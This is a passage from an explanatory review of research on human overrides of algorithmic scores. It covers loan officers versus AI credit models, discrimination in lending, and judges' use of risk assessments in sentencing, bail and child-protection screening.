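The problem is worse where the AI advised refusal. Suppose the invented borrower defaults and the lender loses 30% of the money. The officer's loan loses 48,000 yuan, but the calculation assigns a loss of 36,000 yuan to the AI, so the officer's contribution comes out as −7.5%. If the company had followed the AI's advice, it would have kept the money, so the officer's decision cost it 30% of the loan. The average of −0.5% or +0.2% is therefore a poor guide to whether officers should overrule refusals.

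The right comparison depends on whether the company had money to spare. If it did, refusing the loan would have earned it almost nothing, so the officer's contribution is whatever the loan made or lost. If money was short, the loan replaced one to another borrower, whose chance of default also matters. The company brought its officers back to grow, which suggests that it wanted more loans than the AI would approve.

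### What a sample of approved loans leaves out

The AI had advised refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, or about 11,300, all of which had been approved. The low-side override rate, meaning the share of the AI's refusal recommendations that officers overruled, depends on how many applicants the AI advised refusing in total. The rate would be 56% if that total were 20,000, but only 11% if it were 100,000.

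The sample also contains no high-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants the AI would have approved, because refused applicants have no loans to study. Liu suggested counting these refusals. A share below 5% would cause little concern, but a share of 20% to 30% would call for much more caution about the conditions in which officers seem to do well.

### Soft information

Loan officers at the Chinese company wrote comments on their decisions, which gave Chen and colleagues an unusually direct view of soft information. One officer noted that a client was the plaintiff in a pending court case, which a model that counts lawsuits might treat as a warning. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished.

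In the May 2026 version, officers' contributions were 0.46 percentage points higher on loans where they noted support from the borrower's family, and 0.44 points higher where they explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. Contributions were 0.22 points higher on loans referred by existing clients or acquaintances. These differences are useful, given that the average contribution is close to zero.

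These estimates may also be too high. If an officer learns that a borrower's son will help with the payments, the loan goes ahead and enters the sample, but if the officer learns that the son has refused, the application may end there. Liu thought this selection probably exaggerated the value of soft information. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's credit limit, as far as that limit allowed, the gain from family support fell to 0.13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

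The Chinese AI uses more than 20,000 variables, and the slider had no detectable effect on private firms that were on social media. As models take in more data, fewer applicants are likely to have a relevant fact that only a person can find. A lender should therefore retest what its reviewers add whenever it adds a new data source to the model.

### Incentives

The American car lender imposed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the car) was above 125%. These included a higher interest rate, which made the lender's bid less likely to win. According to Indarte, the lender paid underwriters about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed.

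The underwriters made a disproportionate number of loans just under 125%. Their borrowers in this range were riskier, yet the underwriters charged them less than the machine did. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower. Its profit advantage was 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for loans a little further from the 125% line. Indarte proposed checking whether the underwriters did better than the machine at maximising the underwriters' own pay. This would be a good test of how much of the gap came from incentives and how much from poor judgement.

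At the Chinese company, officers' contributions were one percentage point lower when the officer came from the same home town as the borrower. They were 0.7 percentage points lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. The company encouraged officers to compete on approvals by showing everyone's numbers in real time on a large screen.

On July 1, 2024, the company began judging officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their approvals over the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each. The table shows how much an officer's contribution differed, in percentage points of the amount lent, when each circumstance was present.

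| Circumstance | January to June 2024 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer noted good business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower shared a home town | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

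Officers seem to have made better use of what they learned from borrowers and done fewer favours for people from home. But competition with colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because officers now had to keep up their loan volume while taking more care. The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so something else that happened in mid-2024 could explain part of the shift. The table also doesn't show whether officers' average contribution rose. Still, a lender that adds loan quality to its targets should probably lower the number of loans it expects from each officer.

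### Complexity and fatigue

Lenders often have people decide the hardest loan applications. At the American car lender, underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex and risky ones. The machine's profit advantage was 4.2 percentage points for borrowers who had both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for other borrowers.

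A "complex" file here is one whose recorded facts make default hard to predict, whether or not there is an unusual story behind it. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine-learning model processed recorded facts, or hard information, substantially better than loan officers did. The study used more than 30,000 loan contracts from 2011 to 2015 at a large Chinese small-business lender.

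According to Chen and colleagues, the officers did worse because they used fewer facts, gave too much weight to striking ones and tended to combine them by simply adding them up. For example, an officer might mark down all applicants with high debts equally, though the same debts are far riskier for a business with seasonal sales than for one with steady income.

Part of the machine's advantage over the car lender's underwriters may come from finer pricing, which the lender could also have let them use. In the online appendix, Jansen and colleagues explain that staff followed guidelines that sorted applicants into tiers, with one interest rate for each tier, while the machine put the risk factors into an equation. Suppose a tier covers default risks from 15% to 25%. Its single rate is too low for someone at 24%, and a competitor with different tiers may quote that person more. The lender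 then wins many of the riskiest borrowers in the tier.

The Chinese officers had the most trouble with borrowers who had loans from other institutions. Their contributions were about 1.5 percentage points lower on loans to these borrowers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that such files were too complicated for the officers. In 2026 they used the same measure as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI is better at such cases and officers departed from its advice anyway. The data fit both explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. Better tools might help an officer who can't work out the combined debts. An officer who distrusts the AI may need to see how often it has been right, or the reasons for its advice. In the experiment that Arizona State University described, seeing an AI's reasons helped evaluators disagree with it in the right cases.

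Tiredness had a smaller effect. Contributions were 0.23 points lower at the hours when officers approved the most loans, and 0.39 points lower around national holidays. Each of these factors explains only 1% or 2% of the variation between loans, so a lender couldn't use the time of day to pick out bad decisions, but it could avoid scheduling the hardest files for the busiest hours.

A heavy workload may especially impair loan officers' use of soft information. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, studied a large federal credit union and found that loans based on soft information turned out worse when loan officers were busy. An officer can read an applicant's income on a form, but has to ask about a lawsuit and judge the answer. A lender that wants reviewers to find information the model lacks therefore needs to give them more time per file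 than it takes to check a form.

### Economic shocks

The comparisons so far come from fairly stable times, when past borrowers were a good guide to new ones. Khoei's study of car loans, which found no gap between automated and human decisions before the pandemic, also examines what happened once past borrowers became a less reliable guide. Its main evidence comes from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. At Nissan, the chance that software alone decided a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. Borrowers just above and below these scores were otherwise much alike.

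For loans made after the pandemic began, Khoei estimates that automation raised the chance of default by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months and by 14.3 points within 36 months. The 36-month estimate is surprisingly large, since only 2.7% of all loans near these scores defaulted in that time. It applies only to loans that software decided because the borrower scored just above the line. After adjusting for other factors, Khoei finds that crossing the line made automation only about 5.5 points more likely during the pandemic period. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the estimate scales up a difference in defaults of roughly 0.8 points.

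Khoei found no sign that software and staff had begun to receive different kinds of borrower. But the loans that underwriters approved became smaller and shorter relative to automated loans, and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that underwriters expected layoffs in some industries and realised that government help had inflated credit scores. This is plausible, but Khoei infers it from the loan terms and has no record of what the underwriters were thinking. The automated loans also became more expensive, which may have caused some of the defaults.

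The gap is smaller across lenders' whole portfolios. At fully automated lenders such as Capital One and Ford Credit, the 36-month default rate rose 2.6 percentage points more than at lenders that used both software and staff, such as Ally and Toyota. This comparison is less reliable than the one near the score thresholds because the two groups of lenders may differ in other ways. But it includes riskier borrowers, and the increase was greatest among people with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

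The gap near the thresholds narrowed over the next three years, probably because lenders retrained their models on pandemic data. Some delay is unavoidable, since lenders can't train a model on new defaults until they happen. The delay can reduce lending as well as lead to bad loans. Khoei cites research on online small-business lenders that cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 because they could no longer rely on their models.

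Evidence from before and during the pandemic conflicts on whether staff should handle risky borrowers. Before the pandemic, the machine's advantage was greatest with these borrowers, so a lender had good reason to automate those decisions first. During the pandemic, full automation did the most harm in decisions about these same borrowers.

Having staff read every risky file in ordinary years to guard against a crisis would be expensive and would probably increase defaults in the meantime. A lender can also apply human judgement to its policy rather than to individual files. If managers expect layoffs, they can tighten the cut-off or limit loan sizes without waiting for a new model, although Khoei thinks regulatory approval may slow such changes. The new policy then applies to every automated decision, which is more than a handful of underwriters could review in time.

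## Whether staff discretion reduces or adds discrimination in lending

Staff discretion may raise a lender's profits while treating some borrowers unfairly, or lose money while helping people whose scores are wrong. In the Boston Fed article, Longhofer describes how discretion could help or harm applicants. Lower-income and minority applicants are more likely to have irregular files, so they have the most to gain from human review. But underwriters may also bring in prejudice, intended or not, that a fixed rule would exclude. Because the files under review are unusual, it is hard to show that two similar applicants were treated differently.

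The effect of an override also depends on its direction. Sargeant and colleagues consider a loan officer who overrides an uncertain prediction. Approving a loan despite an unfavourable prediction is the override most likely to help people from groups with sparse data. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about an officer refusing a loan despite a favourable prediction, because a protected group can then end up worse off than if the model had decided alone.

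### Unequal treatment and unequal scores

Arguments about discretion often fail to distinguish between staff treating equal applicants unequally (disparate treatment) and the score itself burdening one group more than another. A lender can have either problem without the other, and fixing one may leave the other unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender that uses the same cut-off score for everyone. In group A 800 people pass, and in group B 600 do. Staff can approve applicants who fail (a low-side override), and those applicants have equally good explanations in both groups. But staff approve 20% of them in group A and only 10% in group B.

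| Process | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff favour group A in overrides | 840 | 640 | 20 points |
| No overrides | 800 | 600 | 20 points |
| Staff treat both groups alike in overrides | 840 | 680 | 16 points |

If the lender bans overrides, the unequal treatment ends, because everyone with the same score gets the same answer. But 40 people in each group lose their loans, and the gap stays at 20 points, whereas fair overrides would have narrowed it.

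Whether the remaining gap is justified depends on whether the scores are accurate. People in group B may really be more likely to default, perhaps because of unfair treatment earlier in their lives, or the scores may overstate their risk. Suppose 100 of the 400 failing applicants in group B have a predicted risk of 12% but a true risk of 8%, because the model doesn't use their record of paying rent. A lender with a cut-off at 10% would refuse all 100, even though it treats everyone with the same score alike.

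The allegations against Earnest included both problems, one in its underwriters' overrides and the other in its scorecard.

### Emergency loans that carried no credit risk

The strongest evidence that discretion can add discrimination comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small American businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed each loan in full and set its size at two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll, so private lenders did not need to judge whether a borrower would repay. But they received far more applications than they could process, and they largely chose whom to serve first.

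*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied 4.2 million of these loans, using business owners' names and locations to predict their race. Twenty small and medium-sized banks switched to automated processing during the programme. Before the switch, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned businesses. Automation raised that share by about 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that didn't automate. Customers saw the same website before and after, so a new design can't have attracted different applicants.

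Part of the increase came from lower processing costs rather than less prejudice. Lenders earned a percentage of each loan, so small loans were hardly worth an employee's time until software made them cheaper to process. This mattered more for Black-owned firms, which borrowed about $24,000 on average, compared with about $110,000 for white-owned firms. After adjusting for loan size, location and other features of the firms, Howell and colleagues still found an effect of 4.3 points. The effect was larger in places with more hostility towards Black people, as measured by racist Google searches and other indicators, which suggests that automation removed some prejudice from lending decisions.

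The data also included about 280,000 completed applications that the online marketplace Lendio sent to lenders almost at random. Applicants did not choose the lender. At the highly automated online lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get a loan. Black-owned firms sent to conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from the programme at all.

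This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but staff had no risk to assess under the programme, so underwriters had no chance to use discretion as intended, by approving applicants despite a bad score. The software checked payroll records and eligibility and did not predict default. A lender can reasonably conclude from these results that it should automate document checks and the order of the queue, but it can't tell from them whether to base loan decisions on a credit score alone.

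### Mortgage refusals after the automated recommendation

In ordinary mortgage lending, staff do have risks to judge. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential records of nearly 9 million American applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had first run each application through one of three automated underwriting programs, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. These programs can't use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can depart from their recommendations.

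Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when Bhutta and colleagues also compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans at the same lender. For Hispanic applicants, the gap fell from 3.1 points to 2 and then to 1. A well-known study from the early 1990s by Munnell and others, which also had detailed data on applicants' finances, found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

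The remaining 2 points include overrides in both directions. Lenders refused minority applicants whom the software had recommended, and approved white applicants whom it hadn't, more often than the recorded facts would explain. This may reflect prejudice, or facts that lenders see but the records leave out, such as savings. Black applicants were also 1.5 points less likely to get a favourable recommendation from the software than white applicants with the same recorded facts. The software can't respond to race, so some other difference must explain this gap.

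Many lenders also apply overlays, which are standards stricter than the software's. To see whether these explained the remaining gap, Bhutta and colleagues measured how often each of the 100 largest lenders refused white applicants with comparable finances. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants also tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants. At the least strict lenders, the gaps were close to zero. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates the role of unequal treatment, and they kept that conclusion when the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2025.

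The argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out prejudice. A strict lender turns down more borderline applicants, so its staff have more chances to treat them unequally. The software found almost no hidden difference in risk for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Lenders often attribute their otherwise unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or facts they couldn't verify. But an applicant may fail on those grounds because an employee gave them less help, and survey data showed that minority borrowers got poorer service.

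If lenders had followed the software's recommendation in every case, Black applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points more likely to be refused, roughly the same gap as in the lenders' actual decisions. As in the invented example, but on a national scale, a ban on overrides would end unequal treatment by staff and leave the overall gap almost unchanged.

Online mortgage lenders, which automate more of the process, had unexplained gaps at least as large as other lenders'. This seems to conflict with the evidence from the pandemic loans, but the settings differ. Regulators watch mortgage decisions closely, and an online lender can still apply strict overlays. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that an earlier study of lending from 2009 to 2015 found that in-person lenders rejected minority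 applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this line of work didn't adjust for applicants' credit scores.

### Which applicants staff rescue

There is evidence that loan officers find good borrowers whom others miss. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, describes research by Jiang, Lee and Maingi on mortgages in 2018 and 2019. Working with a local loan officer raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. That would amount to about 70,000 more purchase loans and nearly 200,000 more refinancings, and the extra borrowers did not appear riskier.

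But the help may not reach everyone equally. Minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected by a minority loan officer than by a white one, according to researchers writing on a World Bank blog. The minority officers probably learned more about these applicants, or took more trouble to find out, rather than favouring them. Favouritism should have made the extra loans turn out worse, but in similar research summarised by the investment firm Alpha Architect, default rates fell when minority officers served minority borrowers.

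Staff discretion may therefore both reduce and add discrimination. It lets staff approve creditworthy people whom the score alone would reject, but an applicant's chance of approval depends partly on who reads the file. A white officer who never asks a Black applicant about a late payment may feel no hostility, yet the application fails because the applicant had no chance to give an explanation that another applicant was able to give. A lender can reduce this problem by having staff ask everyone in the referral band the same questions and record the answers.

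### Bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

Some lenders hope that a fair model will correct staff bias, or that staff will notice when a model is biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both ideas with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

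The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a trust game. Each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. They also did timed sums as a stand-in for work. The bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to, and their pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had repaid. The human resources staff chose whom to hire. Some bankers and staff had no advice, some had advice from a "fair" AI that used age, education, income and an interview score, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans.

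Staff followed neither AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without advice, they somewhat favoured women and Germans overall. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Each person's own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

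In the fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) found no gender or nationality discrimination among bankers who decided alone, so the initial bias came mainly from the hiring decisions. They are inconsistent about gender, writing in the summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women but describing a smaller bias against men in the results chapter.

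The bankers did no better than picking at random, getting back about 109 units for every 100 lent. Following the fair AI would have returned 115, and following the generic one 120. Those two figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the models were trained on the same applicants.

We can learn little about rescue from the experiment, since staff couldn't talk to applicants or ask for an explanation. But it is evidence against relying on a reviewer to spot a discriminatory model. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and the two groups still rated their AIs as equally fair. A lender with a fair model could also stop showing reviewers the facts it has removed from the model, since participants in the experiment could still see gender and nationality on the screen.

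### Disparities that remain in the score

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice between a score and a person. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, a paper for a Chicago Fed conference, Collins, Harvey and Nigro examined 2,266 applications for home improvement loans at one large bank in 1996. They compared applicants below the local median income with those at or above it. For each score, they set a cut-off that would refuse 41.7% of all applicants, the same share the bank had refused.

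| Basis for the decision | Extra refusals among lower-income applicants |
|---|---|
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 points |
| Credit bureau's score alone | 11.4 points |
| Bank's custom score alone | 30.8 points |
| "Judgmental" model | 13.0 points |

A statistical model, not an underwriter, produced the decisions in the last row. It was fitted to the bank's past approvals and used the bureau score, the number of black marks on the credit record and whether the applicant was already a customer. Collins and colleagues present the result as support for judgemental review, but the bank's real decisions, in which staff did take part, had a much larger gap.

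The comparison is more useful as evidence of how a score's inputs affect the gap. The custom score counted income directly. In a version of the custom model re-estimated on the bank's decisions, removing three variables (income, highest credit limit and number of inquiries from finance companies) cut the gap from 24.7 points to 14.4. The study has no repayment data, so it can't show whether those variables predicted default well enough to justify the extra refusals. A lender should test this before deciding whether to keep them.

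A newer study, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), used repayment records to audit 79,251 personal loans from 2019 on an American online platform where software made every approval and pricing decision. It compared the profits on loans to different groups because default rates can mislead. If a lender correctly approves borrowers with a 2% risk of default in one group and an 8% risk in another, the second group will default more often even though the lender has treated everyone alike. But if the lender prices each loan accurately for its risk, returns should be similar.

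On the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more. Coots and colleagues trace the differences partly to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers rebuilt one from the same variables, and they had to infer race and gender from names and addresses.

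These women paid more than their risk warranted, even though no employee had treated them unfairly. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but Coots and colleagues say it would break fair lending law. A lender can still look for other data that make its estimates more accurate for women, as rent records might for group B in the example.

Removing staff ends unequal treatment only if the software can't be influenced by race. The platform's model never received the applicant's race, but a language model that reads a whole application might. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* carries the abstract of an experiment by Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang that varied the applicant's race in real loan applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise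 identical ones. The disparities could be eliminated, according to the headline, but a lender first has to find them. It can submit the same file twice with only the applicant's race changed, which is a cleaner test than it could run on an underwriter, who would remember the first file.

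## How courts, public agencies and insurers have used scores

Outside lending, the person who sees the score usually makes the final decision. Many American criminal courts use risk assessments, which score a defendant's chance of missing a court date or committing another crime, but judges are allowed to disagree with them. Child protection agencies, employment offices and health insurers use scores under similar rules. How often staff depart from the score varies widely.

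| Where | Formal rule | Departures from the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | Judges may reject a recommendation to avoid jail or prison | 56% of those recommendations |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, bail | Judges may reject the recommendation | 24.5% of cases |
| Four counties in Utah, bail | Judges may reject the recommendation | About 52% of cases |
| Allegheny County, child protection | Staff need a supervisor's approval to reject a high-risk flag | 34% of flagged calls |
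| Poland, employment services | Staff may change the profile a computer assigns | 0.58% of cases |

Staff departed from the scores least often in Poland, where they could change the result, and much more often in Allegheny County, where they needed permission. The rates are only roughly comparable because they have different denominators.

### Advice that judges could ignore

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing in July 2002. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. The score covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. If someone scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation.

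Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside them must give written reasons. A ticked box recommending a lighter sentence added that sentence to the range the guidelines allowed. The usual sentence also stayed within the range, so a judge could reject the recommendation without explaining why.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed it in only 44% of cases. It still influenced them. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than very similar defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. (Most cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors shared in these choices.)

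Yet the overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders didn't change. The state had meant the score only to identify people for leniency, but judges seem to have become harsher with defendants it didn't identify. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges also considered blame, which the score didn't measure. They have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. But being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. After courts began using the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. In simulations where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points.

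In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. This makes a judge's override harder to assess than an underwriter's. A lender can reasonably judge an underwriter's approvals by profits and defaults. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old out of prison may accept that the risk of reoffending is high and still think prison is wrong, so a later offence doesn't prove the judge made a mistake.

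Advice can also be too vague to use. In 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool meant to advise judges on when to order a background report on a defendant. By then, after years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a small text box. It showed "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk was either low or high, and "NA" otherwise, so judges couldn't use it to tell low-risk defendants from high-risk ones.

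In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which some called "useless" or "a waste of time". Algorithm aversion does not seem to fully explain this, because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised the tool. Pruss blames changes to the display, differences in how counties ordered reports, and poor communication with judges. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but the commission's analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

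### One bail tool in two states

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment in bail decisions. Using only age and criminal history, it scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and may add a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, which judges may reject.

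*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The trial therefore shows how often judges agreed with the tool when they had not seen its scores.

Interim data from the trial appear in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a similar trial in Utah, whose percentages appear to be shares of all cases. Adding up the disagreements in both gives this comparison:

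| | Judge and tool disagreed, score hidden | Judge and tool disagreed, score shown | Usual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30.1% | 24.5% | Tool recommends cash bail, judge doesn't require it |
| Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% | Tool recommends release without bail, judge requires cash |

In both places, showing the score brought roughly 6 in every 100 decisions into line with the recommendation. The rest of the agreement would have occurred anyway, but it is easily mistaken for an effect of the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on court tools, reports that judges in the Wisconsin trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In the interim data, 70% is how often judges who hadn't seen the recommendations agreed with them.

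The same tool was harsher than the judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, and more lenient than the judges in Utah. In Dane County, the judge held a live hearing, where a defence lawyer could mention the defendant's job or family. In Utah, judges made the first bail decision from a file, with no statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up. Judges may be harsher when they have read only the police account, but the trials didn't test this, and the two places also used different formulas for the recommendations.

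*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results from Dane County. The scores influenced judges. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But the scores didn't significantly change new criminal activity, which followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

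Judges would probably not have made better decisions by following the tool more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that relying on the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect. The scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well, and bail itself changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Setting bail may therefore make no difference to what a defendant does, unlike refusing a loan, which rules out a default on it.

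This is why Imai and colleagues want scores to take account of what would happen under each possible decision. They divide defendants into four groups:

- **Safe:** no new arrest, with or without cash bail.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest only if the judge doesn't require bail.
- **Backlash:** a new arrest only if the judge does require it.
- **Hopeless:** a new arrest either way.

An ordinary risk score treats "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants alike, since both would be rearrested if released without bail, but bail is useful only for the "preventable" ones. The Utah data also show how hard the groups are to tell apart. In some cases, the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation. Among the defendants in those cases whom the tool would have released without bail, police rearrested 14% of those who got cash bail and 9.8% of those who didn't within two years. These raw figures could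 mean that the judges spotted the riskier people or that bail made some people more likely to offend.

### Recommendations and blame

In June 2011, Kentucky began advising judges not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk levels. Judges could already see those levels, and the risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright (2025) could study the effect of adding the advice in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

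Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Part of the rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

The likely reason is that judges may face public anger if someone they release without bail commits a crime, and following a recommendation lets them share the blame with whoever designed it.

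Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by up to 300%. Yet after judges began to use it, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame for lenient sentences they had previously been afraid to impose.

Removing a recommendation can also have a large effect. Albright cites Hausman's study of the American immigration enforcement agency, where release rates fell by half after the risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

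Kentucky's judges followed the lenient advice unevenly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that racial disparities grew after the policy. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the advice more often. Judges also overrode it more often for Black than for white defendants with low or moderate risk.

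Differences between counties would widen the racial gap even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow the lenient advice 80% of the time. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 40% of the time. The advice then benefits 66% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants. To fix this, the state would have to persuade the second county's judges to use the advice. If the same judge overrode the advice unequally, individual files would need to be compared, as in a fair lending examination.

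In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities. But in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also harsher with them than with white defendants who had the same score.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Some judges improve on a score when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain.

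Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they compared that group with the 800 the algorithm rated safest. Any difference in missed court dates and new arrests then reflects whom the judge chose, not how lenient the judge was. Outcomes for detained defendants are missing (the selective labels problem), but cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from differences between strict and lenient judges.

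Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so that group includes only about six judges.

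An override report wouldn't have identified those six, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar scores and recorded characteristics. They had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

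A cap on overrides would restrict people with good and bad judgment equally. An institution with enough data on how each person's decisions turned out could instead let those with good records override freely and require the others to get approval. This is easier for a lender than for a court, which can't readily take discretion away from a sitting judge.

Whether the test is fair also depends on what the law allows judges to consider. In this city, bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, so those outcomes are a fair measure of their decisions. In Virginia's sentencing courts, the same test would count a judge's mercy towards a young defendant as an error.

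### When staff need permission to disagree

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a model has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

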